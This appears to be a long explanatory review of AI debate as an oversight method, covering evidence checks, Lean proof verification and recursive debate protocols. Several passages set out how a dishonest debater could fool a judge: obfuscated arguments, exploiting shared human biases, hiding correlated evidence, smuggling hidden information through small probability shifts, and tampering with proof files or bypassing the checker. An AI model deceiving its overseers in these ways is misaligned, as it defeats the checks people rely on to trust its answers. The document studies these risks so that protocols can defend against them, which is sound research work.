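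SIFT's last step withdraws a "supported" verdict only if it finds a passage that contradicts the claim, so it can still accept a claim pieced together from two unrelated articles. Dey and Collomosse add a program that scores every run of three sentences against the full claim and can withdraw the verdict when none strongly supports the claim. For Qwen3 4B on 5PILS, another collection with several documents per claim, this raised WSP from 55.5% to 77.5% without changing accuracy.

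That gain is partly circular, since the program uses the same entailment model that calculates WSP. With a different model as scorer, the score rose from 46.0% to 61.5%, a smaller but still substantial gain. The program can't repair a citation about the wrong street, because it can't add a passage that the earlier steps missed.

### From fact-checking to debate

Dey and Collomosse's experiments involve no debaters, so their figures don't show how often debaters misuse evidence. They also tested only small models. A fact-checker has no reason to prefer a misleading passage, but a debater that has to defend a wrong answer may look for one. Wrong entities might be rare in debates because an opponent can easily expose them, and undercutters might be more common.

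Scoring the evidence separately from the verdict does carry over to debate. An experimenter could ask each judge to name the quotation that decided the debate, then calculate the share of these quotations that support the verdict. If accuracy rose during training while this share fell, the judges would be reaching correct verdicts more often but relying on worse evidence.

The failure types would also help an opponent make specific objections. A judge who knows nothing about traffic can settle whether a report is about Mill Street or Mill Lane, but an objection like "that evidence is weak" invites a long argument. An opponent can add the most to an automatic check by finding undercutters, such as the roadworks, because it has an incentive to look for them.

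Narrowing a debate to one small claim, as OpenAI's rules require, removes context just as splitting a claim does. A judge should therefore compare the evidence with the debater's original wording before accepting the result.

A debater trained against an entailment test could learn to pass it by claiming less. "Police recorded seven injuries" is easy to support with a quotation, but it doesn't answer the question of whether the lanes worked.

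### Evidence that only makes a claim likely

Entailment is too strict a standard for many good arguments. No set of injury figures entails that the lanes made Mill Street safer, because the figures could be the same if a new speed limit had been responsible. The same is true of most arguments from samples to populations, from past to future and from symptoms to causes. The evidence can make the conclusion very likely, but not certain.

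An auditor who required evidence to entail the claim would favor worse evidence. A press release saying "The new lanes have made Mill Street safer" entails the debater's claim, but a careful comparison of Mill Street with ten similar streets gives a much better reason to believe the claim without entailing it. Dey and Collomosse acknowledge that their six questions suit claims about events better than long causal chains and statistical claims.

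A debater can make any such argument pass by adding its warrant as a premise, but someone then has to check the warrant.

WarrantScore, the measure for peer reviews, is less strict and tests only whether the missing warrant is plausible. Mori and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who rejects a paper because many studies have already examined its topic. The evidence may be accurate, but the warrant, that nobody should publish on a well-studied topic, is doubtful.

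The full WarrantScore depends heavily on a review's length, so the average warrant rating is more informative here. Mori and colleagues compared 500 reviews that a language model had labelled sufficient with 500 that it had labelled deficient. The average rating was 0.28 for the sufficient reviews and 0.23 for the deficient ones. The share of claims with any evidence was similar in both groups, at 0.44 and 0.46. They then padded each review with summaries of its own content. The average rating rose only from 0.26 to 0.27, while the full WarrantScore rose from 105 to 175.

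Rating the warrants therefore seems to detect something that counting evidence misses. But the model may not have been judging the inferences, since a simple measure of how similar each claim was in meaning to its evidence separated the two groups of reviews about as well. A debater could easily score well on that measure by repeating its claim in slightly different words.

### Critical questions

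Another way to test such arguments is to ask about the typical weak points of their kind. The philosopher Douglas Walton collected common patterns of everyday argument, known as argumentation schemes, and listed critical questions for each. The standard collection is *Argumentation Schemes* (2008) by Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno. An argument that fits a scheme gives a listener reason to accept its conclusion until someone asks a critical question that the arguer can't answer.

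| Type of argument | Some of its critical questions |
|---|---|
| From correlation to cause | Is there really a correlation? Could it be a coincidence? Could some third factor be causing both things? |
| From expert opinion | Is the person an expert in this field? What exactly did the expert assert? Do other experts agree? |
| From analogy | Do the two cases differ in a way that matters? Is there another similar case where the conclusion is false? |

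The argument about Mill Street goes from a correlation to a cause. To establish the correlation, the debater needs the number of injuries per ride as well as the police counts, because fewer people may have cycled while the street was closed.

Coincidence is a serious possibility with counts as small as twelve and seven. If each of the nineteen injuries had been equally likely to happen in either year, at least twelve would have happened in the first year about 18% of the time. The speed limit is a possible third factor, which the debater could address by comparing Mill Street with streets that had the same limit but no lanes.

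A judge can ask these questions without knowing anything about traffic, so they are useful in debates about unfamiliar subjects. Judging the answers can be much harder. If the debater replies that a regression model controlled for the speed limit, the judge has to decide whether the model was any good. The debate could then continue on that narrower question.

A dishonest opponent could also misuse the questions by asking every one on the list just to use up the honest debater's space. Theorists of argument commonly distinguish between questions that an arguer has to answer as soon as someone asks them and questions that the asker must first support with some evidence. For example, a debater who cites a doctor on a medical question should be ready to say what the doctor's field is, but an opponent who suggests that the doctor is biased should have to give a reason.

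The answers usually make a claim more or less likely without settling it, so labeling it only "supported" or "unsupported" loses information. *ODYSSEY* (Mahadevan, 2026) describes software that builds models of a subject from documents and grades claims on a five-level scale, from unsupported through plausible to directly confirmed. The software also records the objections that limit each claim and the contexts where its argument applies. A judge could similarly record that the Mill Street argument is plausible for now but would fail if the speed limit took effect in the same year.

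### Formal proof

In mathematics, entailment is the right standard, and software can check it at every step. A debater can write its proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. A small part of Lean, the kernel, then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps. The proof has to be far more detailed than usual because, as Anthropic explains, proofs for human readers skip many obvious steps, while a Lean proof must include every one.

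The kernel's result does not depend on how appealing the conclusion is or how confidently the argument is written. Like any software, the kernel can have bugs, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. The article describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 17 million lines of Lean long, that an Anthropic mathematician found with Claude. No person could read it all, but the organization that develops Lean ran the checker and announced the next day that it had full confidence in the proof.

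Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports the most extensive test of a published argument so far. The theorem is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling some 15,000 pages. Engineers and mathematicians at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

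The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and conditions that authors forgot to state. Axiom also reports 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, the most substantial of which concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) concludes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they used a different route around the faulty argument.

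So even here, a correct conclusion had rested partly on an argument that didn't establish it. The small number of serious problems is reassuring about human experts, but it is weaker evidence about AI debaters. The mathematicians were trying to get the proof right, and other specialists relied on their work for decades. A debater's proof would be new, and the debater might have been trained to convince a judge.

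Formalization used to be too slow for this kind of use. Mathematicians expected a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years, but dozens of Claude agents finished one in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* states that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no unproved placeholders. An auditor should always check both points. An extra axiom is an assumption that the kernel accepts without proof, so a debater could use one to hide a warrant it can't defend.

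### What the formal statement means

A proof assistant's kernel checks that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what the debater claimed in ordinary language. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which cannot be negative, so a formula can look right to a reader but mean something else.

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check because it fits on one line and uses elementary concepts: no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Other statements depend on long chains of definitions, and a mistake in any definition can change the theorem.

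A formal proof can differ from the written proof it is meant to match. In September 2026, OpenAI published a paper proving that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. It also published Lean code that it described as a formalization of the paper's results. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge, compared the two and found that the Lean versions of several intermediate results assume stronger bounds on the derivatives of the functions involved than the paper does. A result that needs stronger conditions applies to fewer cases, so the code proves less than the paper states at these points. Similarly, a debater might claim that protected lanes reduce injuries everywhere but prove it only for streets with light traffic.

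This doesn't undermine the main theorem. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI suggests its models may have found two different proofs. But the successful check doesn't prove that the paper's own argument is correct. In a debate, the judge reads the written argument, so a debater could present a faulty explanation next to a valid certificate for something slightly different.

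*Unit* (2026), which describes a new proof checker, cites this case and suggests matching each lemma or step in a detailed written proof to a named item in the formal one, so that readers can compare them. This helps people find differences, but it doesn't prove that there are none, and no program can guarantee a faithful translation in general.

The proof that Yang–Mills theory exists, another result by an OpenAI model, led to a disagreement about the theorem itself. Yang–Mills theory underlies modern particle physics, and putting it on a firm mathematical footing is part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists checked that the Lean formalization corresponded to the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, and they didn't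 have to, because Lean's kernel had checked the steps.

The mathematical physicist Peter Woit disputes that the formal statement matches the official description of the problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he argues that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description explicitly excludes unless one also proves further properties. Someone has to resolve this by comparing the two and deciding whether they describe the same problem, since running the checker again can't settle it.

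AI systems may be worse at writing definitions and statements than at finding proofs. Testa (2026), a mathematician at Warwick, reports in the slides *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* that definitions and statements written by AI tend to miss the intended meaning more often than those written by people. Testa also warns that AI could exploit Lean's flexibility to bypass the kernel or tamper with the files it produces. An auditor should therefore run the check on a separate, trusted installation rather than rely on the debater's report that the proof passed.

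Debate could be useful here. The kernel would check the proof, and the opponent would look for a case where the formal statement doesn't match the original claim. If the claim is that a conference schedule has no conflicts, the opponent might find that the formal definition of a conflict covers only sessions that start at the same time. It could then show the judge a speaker booked from 10:00 to 11:00 in one room and from 10:30 to 11:30 in another. The judge could see the problem without reading the proof.

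A formal proof of a claim about the world also needs premises that no proof kernel can check, for example that only the lanes changed on Mill Street.

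## Choosing what to check in an argument too large to read

A human judge, unlike a proof kernel, can't check every step of a very long argument. If a debater supports its claim with a thousand sub-claims and the judge has time to check only three, someone has to choose which three. Theorists have designed several debate protocols for making this choice, which differ mainly in who chooses and how much the chooser has to know.

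### The argument as a tree

In these protocols, the debater splits its main claim into *q* sub-claims and says whether each is true. An aggregation rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as "all must hold" or "most must hold", turns these answers into a verdict on the main claim. The debater can split any sub-claim in the same way. After *d* levels, the pieces are small enough for the judge to decide directly. The full tree ends in *q*ᵈ of these pieces, but a debate follows only one path, and the judge decides only the piece at its end.

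This assumes that everyone can see the sub-claims, what the debater says about each, and the rule that combines them. Above all, it assumes that the split into sub-claims is valid, meaning that correct answers to them would give the correct verdict on the main claim. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, require that people can easily verify this for each split. A debater loses immediately if it proposes a split that fails this test. The test may also reject valid splits that are too hard to verify.

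The argument from injuries per ride on Mill Street would fail this test, because its two sub-claims are true but don't settle whether the lanes worked. Someone has to reject such a split before the debate continues, since checking the sub-claims won't reveal the problem.

### Why perfect debaters can settle so much

A judge working alone can answer only questions it can work out in a reasonable time. If an AI system may offer a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are easy to check, such as whether a sudoku can be solved. If an opposing system may then reply, the judge can settle whether there is a statement that survives every possible reply. A third turn lets the judge settle whether there is a statement for which every reply has an answer, and each further turn adds another layer in the same way.

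The judge sees only one exchange, but perfect debaters choose each move by considering every exchange that could follow. Similarly, a beginner who counts the score after a perfectly played game of Go learns which player could have forced a win from the start. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate between perfect players can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that also grows polynomially.

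Irving and colleagues use the example of counting all the primes below some huge number. If the number has about 100 binary digits, there are roughly 10³⁰ candidates, far too many to test one by one. But the debaters can repeatedly halve the range in dispute, as in the billion-step computation. After about 100 halvings, one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

A judge can decide a debate after reading only a tiny part of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the judge has to read in *Debate is efficient with your time*. One debater writes out the result of every elementary step of a computation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. The judge reads the location of that step, its stated result and its two inputs. For a computation of about a billion steps, this comes to 33 bits, 30 of them for the location.

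However, this only works if the opponent can find the error. An opponent with limited computing power might detect that the total is wrong but be unable to work out which half to challenge.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that this one is not. The dishonest debater still says that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which without factoring the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. The opponent has to guess a range, which the dishonest debater then splits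 again.

This is an obfuscated argument, and a debater can build one without any number theory. To defend a false claim F, it picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two statements is false, in the logician's sense of "implies", because either A is false or A is true and doesn't imply F. An opponent can be certain that F is false and still not know which statement to attack. The debater can split both statements again by the same method. After ten rounds it has 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false.

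The problem also arises outside cryptography. In 2020, the OpenAI team that had run the physics debates reported that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such arguments in ordinary language for every physics question they had studied.

If neither side can show a flaw, the judge learns very little. Someone who checks 100 of the 1,024 statements at random will miss the false one about 90% of the time. The honest debater can say there must be a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. An expert may sense from experience that an argument takes an odd route, but a judge can't check that.

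The OpenAI team concluded that failing to find flaws is evidence that an argument is sound only if random checks would probably have found a flaw had there been one. They would if the argument is short enough to check most of it, or robust enough that its conclusion can be false only if many of its steps are. Researchers have tried both approaches in later protocols. This matters for debate as a safety method because *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments.

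### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the recursion. One debater carries out the whole task and writes down every step. The critic reads all the steps and can dispute one, and the judge checks only that one. Any flaw now has to be in a written step, so a critic that checks every step will find it.

The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. The honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, and it has the advantage even over an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument.

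This covers problems whose solutions a person with enough patience could verify by reading a complete argument. The argument may be far too long for anyone to read in practice, but it must be short enough for the AI systems to write and check in full.

The protocol also allows for disagreement among judges. Suppose a debater reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn leaves out a study, judging its method clearly flawed. The debater has to estimate how likely a person is to agree with that judgment, say 75%. If the critic objects, the judge puts the question to many people. The debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

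How accurate the estimate has to be depends on how sensitive the final result is to small shifts in opinion. If a shift of one percentage point in the individual judgments can move the probability of the final result by at most *K* points, the number of judgments needed grows with *K*². This number doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it can be very large. For *K* = 1, the estimate has to be accurate to within 1/600, and the published formula gives about 20 million judgments, though the constants in such proofs can often be improved a great deal.

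The margin of error also lets a debater convey information about something other than the answer. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can do this by slightly shifting its stated probabilities, and still win with a correct answer. Each shift reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for persistent deviations across rounds, which limits how much the debater can convey but gives the judge more work.

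The main drawback is that the debater has to write everything out. A debater defending a large piece of software would have to explain how and why every part of it works. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, a tree with three levels of splitting ends in 970,299 pieces. The judge would have to look at only one, but the debater would have to write them all and the critic would have to check them all.

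### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, the debaters don't have to write out the whole tree, and the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover is the debater that defends an answer. The estimator is a critic whose only job is to say how likely each claim is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. The prover gets a small reward if a random draw with that probability agrees with its answer.
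2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely each combination of them is.
4. A random draw from these probabilities decides which sub-claims count as true, and the aggregation rule gives a result for the parent claim. The prover gains if this result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
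5. The prover chooses one sub-claim, ideally the one where it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. At the last level, the judge's verdict replaces the random draw.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. The stakes rise with each round, so the judge's verdict at the end carries the most weight.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. If the prover can choose which sub-claim the judge rules on, it can bet that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 if the sub-claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average it gains nothing, because it can't find the flaw in its own argument either. In the earlier kind of recursive debate, the critic would have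 to name the false sub-claim.

A dishonest estimator could use the same kind of doubt against a good argument. Suppose a claim requires 100 sub-claims to be true, and all of them are. The estimator says that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. It therefore gives each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true and the main claim no chance. Its estimate for the main claim is completely wrong, but the prover can't point to any sub-claim where it is off by more than one percentage point.

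The prover therefore needs a stable decomposition, in which small doubts cannot add up like this. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever the chance of error on each sub-claim is at most ε, the chance of a wrong verdict on the parent claim is at most ρε. In the example, a 1% chance of error on each sub-claim makes the verdict certain to be wrong, so ρ is 100.

This definition corrects an earlier one. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol in June 2025, but the main theorem in an early version of the paper was wrong because that version defined stability with conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error.

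The corrected theorem gives two guarantees:

- An honest prover that can answer every sub-question and has a stable decomposition earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that limits its average earnings to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions it answers correctly. This estimator needs more computation than the prover, but not vastly more if each split has few sub-claims.

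Only the first guarantee requires stability. If the prover can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the protocol will usually reject the claim, but instability doesn't help a false claim pass.

The second guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the prover might still get away with a false answer to some of them. It also needs an estimator that has adapted to that prover. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2³𐞥, which is about a billion for ten sub-claims per split and impractically large for 99. Barnes, who had led the OpenAI experiments, praised the formal work in a comment on the 2025 post, but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down.

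### Checking a sub-claim at random

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 needs the same kind of stability, but it is simpler and gives stronger guarantees. The critic no longer estimates anything. It measures how easily errors could overturn the argument and then chooses a sub-claim at random:

1. The debater answers the main question.
2. It splits the question into *q* sub-claims and says whether each is true. The aggregation rule must turn these answers into the debater's answer to the main question, or the debater loses.
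3. The critic calculates the argument's sensitivity, ρ. If ρ is above a limit set in advance, the debater loses.
4. Otherwise, the critic draws a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. The debater has to defend its answer to that sub-claim by splitting it in turn.
5. After *d* levels, the judge decides the last sub-claim. The debater wins if its answer matches the judge's.

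The measure ρ is known in complexity theory as fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, the critic gives each sub-claim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more. Consider every set of sub-claims whose answers, if reversed together, would change the verdict. The weights in each such set must add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight that meets this condition is ρ:

ρ = min Σᵢ *t*ᵢ, where Σ *t*ᵢ ≥ 1 over every set that would change the verdict

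The critic draws sub-claim *i* with probability *t*ᵢ/ρ. If the debater's main answer is wrong, correcting all its wrong answers to the sub-claims would change the verdict. The sub-claims it got wrong therefore have a total weight of at least 1, and the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing one of them.

Suppose a debater says that most of the 99 papers on some question, 66 of them, support its claim. If most of the papers don't support it, at most 49 do, so the debater has misreported at least 17 of the 66. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17/66 chance, about 26%, of finding a misreported one. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 makes ρ equal to 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues round the proportions to two thirds and one sixth, which gives exactly 4.

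If the debater says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error would change the majority. The critic might have to check all 50 to find it.

| Papers said to support the claim | Errors needed to overturn the majority | Chance that one random check finds an error | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
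| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The chances in the table are minimums for a false main claim. A debater whose true count is 50 can't get around the limit by saying 66. Sixteen of the 66 reports would then be false, and a random check would find one 24% of the time, so the debater may lose even though its claim is true.

At each level, a debater with a wrong answer has at least a 1/ρ chance of having to defend another wrong answer at the next level. Over *d* levels, a run of the protocol therefore catches the original wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, that probability is 1 in 64. At that rate, a 95% chance of catching a false claim would take 191 runs, each ending in one verdict by the judge. A full search of a tree with *q* = 99 would cover 970,299 pieces.

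Honesty is a dominant strategy in this game, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. The debater always wins if the main claim is true and it has a suitable decomposition, every part of which it can answer correctly. If the claim is false, a critic that follows the instructions will almost certainly catch the debater after enough runs. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, this holds for each individual question, and the critic doesn't have to adapt to a particular debater.

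Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgments comes from queries. When the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split and the final questions are all different, finding the right answer reliably takes on the order of ρᵈ queries. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, being right 95% of the time takes at least 58 queries. The count includes the critic's predictions of what a person would say as well as the judge's verdicts, so it doesn't contradict the result that a judge may need to examine only one step. A protocol could get around this limit only by using other information about how people form their judgments.

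### How much does the critic contribute?

The critic in this protocol solves a mathematical problem and makes a random choice, without needing to know which sub-claims are false. An ordinary program could do this for simple rules. The calculation could be difficult for complicated rules, because there may be a condition for every possible combination of errors.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the second debater. They object that debate assumes two equally capable systems, one of which is truthful. In their protocols, a single AI system proves its answer to a verifier that makes spot checks. One kind of protocol works for computations whose result stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong, and its most efficient version makes on the order of 1/ε checks. Another kind doesn't need this robustness but requires the source of answers to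 have a simple algebraic structure, a condition that may fit a database better than human judgment.

Choosing checks based on the argument is somewhat more efficient. A random check would find one of the 17 misreported papers 17% of the time if drawn from all 99 papers, and 26% of the time if drawn from the 66 that the debater cited. Li and colleagues' protocol also lets the debater split its claim during the debate, whereas Chen and colleagues need a description of the whole computation at the start.

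A critic that knows which paper the debater misreported should be able to do better than a random draw by naming it. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol can use the critic's knowledge to get past their limit. In practice, a protocol could let the critic name a flaw when it knows of one and otherwise choose what to check at random. This would help with ordinary mistakes, but not with obfuscated arguments, where the critic has no specific flaw to name.

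### Arguments that depend on one fact

Li and colleagues regard the limit on sensitivity as natural, since one should distrust an argument that relies on many fuzzy judgments and would fail if any one of them were wrong. But some good arguments also fail if any one part is wrong. A mathematical proof fails if one step does, and a program with one serious security hole is insecure. When all the sub-claims must hold, ρ equals the number of sub-claims, which is why the conference organizer needed hundreds of random checks.

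Splitting the argument into fewer parts at a time doesn't help. In the count of primes, each split has two parts that must both be right, so ρ is only 2. But after 100 levels, ρᵈ is 2¹⁰⁰, which is about how many numbers there are to test.

A legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions, was the motivating example for doubly-efficient debate. A contract is sound only if every passage is, and a random check is unlikely to find the comma. Writing everything out still works because an AI system can read the whole contract and point to the comma. In their work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical sub-claims and leave less exact claims to debate.

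Many causal arguments also depend on single facts. A debater might argue that the protected lanes on Mill Street reduced injuries, on the grounds that it has ruled out every other cause. One missed cause is enough to defeat this argument. The debater could make it more robust by showing that injuries fell in most of 99 cities that built such lanes, but that is evidence about protected lanes in general, and Mill Street might be an exception.

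Honest mistakes are also a problem for robust arguments. The guarantee for the honest debater assumes that it answers every sub-question correctly. An honest debater that gets one final question in a hundred wrong would lose about 1% of its runs. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, a debater with a false main claim might lose only 1.6% of its runs, so the judge would need thousands of runs to tell the two apart. If a single loss in 191 runs counted as failure, the honest debater would fail about 85% of the time.

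### Shared errors and correlated evidence

The proofs treat human judgment as an oracle, a fixed source that answers any question put to it, but real judges make mistakes. Irving (2025) explains in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that a protocol can correct for random errors by asking often enough, but mistakes that most people share need a separate solution.

For example, suppose judges tend to trust any study with a large sample. The debater could include 17 large but badly flawed studies among the 66 it cites. The critic would draw one of them about a quarter of the time, as the theory predicts, but the judge would accept it. The debater writes the sub-claims, so it can look for questions that people tend to get wrong.

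Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, lists this problem among its open research questions and asks whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate could block questions that exploit human bias.

The aggregation rule can also be wrong when every judgment is right. If a majority consists of 66 out of 99 papers, and 40 of the 66 analyzed the same faulty dataset, that one error could overturn the result. A random check might confirm that each sampled paper reports what the debater says it does without revealing that the papers share a dataset. The mouse studies had the same problem.

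*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that people could combine correct pieces of AI research into overconfident conclusions about safety. A post on the same work adds that debate and similar methods may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. A judge could require the debater to group papers that share data before counting them, but the judge would need to know which papers those are. A debater that benefits from counting them separately has no reason to mention the overlap.

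### Training language models on the game

The theorems describe what good players would do, but they don't show that training will produce such players. Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether it does in *When Debate Fails*, a paper for an AAAI symposium. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on prover-estimator debate, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. Stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge.

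They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and the prover to earn rewards in the game. Neither learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. Its prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover hardly changed its behavior from the original model's. Training the larger models for longer didn't solve the problem.

Guan and Hou compare the theory's assumptions with what happened:

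| The theory assumes that | In the experiment |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives accurate probabilities | Its accuracy varied widely and did not consistently improve |
| Small errors in sub-claims don't change the verdict much | Sub-claims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support |
| Each side learns to respond well to the other | The prover barely changed |
| The final verdicts are reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

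Guan and Hou conclude that the failures were structural, and not simply due to the models' size. The experiment is too limited to establish that. All the models were small and the trees were shallow, and training the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 rounds took four days. The prover hardly learned anything, so the results can't show what a skilled prover would do. Guan and Hou also didn't test obfuscated arguments, and they say that their results don't refute the protocol.

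The drifting sub-claims are still a useful warning. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the first sub-claim did not properly represent the main claim, and the second was not directly related to the first. The judge's verdict on the last sub-claim was therefore weak evidence about the original answer. Stronger models would probably write more coherent sub-claims, but this experiment did not directly reward coherence. Guan and Hou suggest measuring how well sub-claims fit their parent claims before any reinforcement learning, and training the estimator on a set of good sub-claims first.

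## Testing whether the judge checks arguments or repeats them

However a protocol chooses the claim to check, the judge can decide it by working through the critic's objection or by taking the critic's word for it. Both methods give the same verdict as long as the critic is right, so the judge's accuracy doesn't show which one the judge used. The difference matters when the critic is mistaken or has learned to mislead.

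Elasky and colleagues looked for this difference in their experiments on code and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The judge saw the whole problem, so it could have checked any critique. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid.

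### Scoring the judge

A judge that accepts nearly everything can look accurate. If 60 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts all 100, it is right 60% of the time without having checked anything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and wrong answers and averages the two scores. The score for each class is:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

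For correct answers, a hit is a correct answer the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong answer it accepts, and a miss is a correct answer it rejects. For wrong answers, a hit is a wrong answer the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct answer it rejects, and a miss is a wrong answer it accepts. The judge that accepts everything scores 0.75 on correct answers and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.375.

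The table compares debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer and nobody replies. A point is 0.01 of macro-F1. The verification rate is the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, such as tracing the program or constructing a counterexample. Each range covers versions with and without the later speeches.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Verification rate without critic | Verification rate with critic |
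|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | Code | +14.0 points | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B / 20B | Code | +1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The last two gains are too small to distinguish from zero.

The size of a gain depends heavily on how well the judge does in consultancy, without a critic. The judge was originally instructed to distrust the proposer's defense and devise its own test. With simpler instructions, the 35B Qwen judge's score in consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77 while its score in debate hardly changed, so the gain fell to 7.3 points. With the 122B model as judge and the original instructions, the gain was only 3.3 points.

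Macro-F1 can also favor debate unfairly, because consultancy tends to make judges accept more answers, and that alone can lower the score. If half the answers are correct, a judge that accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random scores only 0.40. A reader raised this objection to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by the same researchers. They replied that plain accuracy had also risen, by 8 to 11 points, for the three pairs that debate had helped.

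### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. The judge must also verify the critique rather than take it on trust and summarize it.

The critic had a clear advantage over the judge in the three pairs that debate helped. In the two pairs where critiques didn't help, the advantage was slightly negative (gpt-oss) or only 0.7 points (the smaller Qwen pair). All the debater models were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that can't explain the difference. The judge's own ability to solve the problems doesn't explain it either, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself but still gained a lot from the critic.

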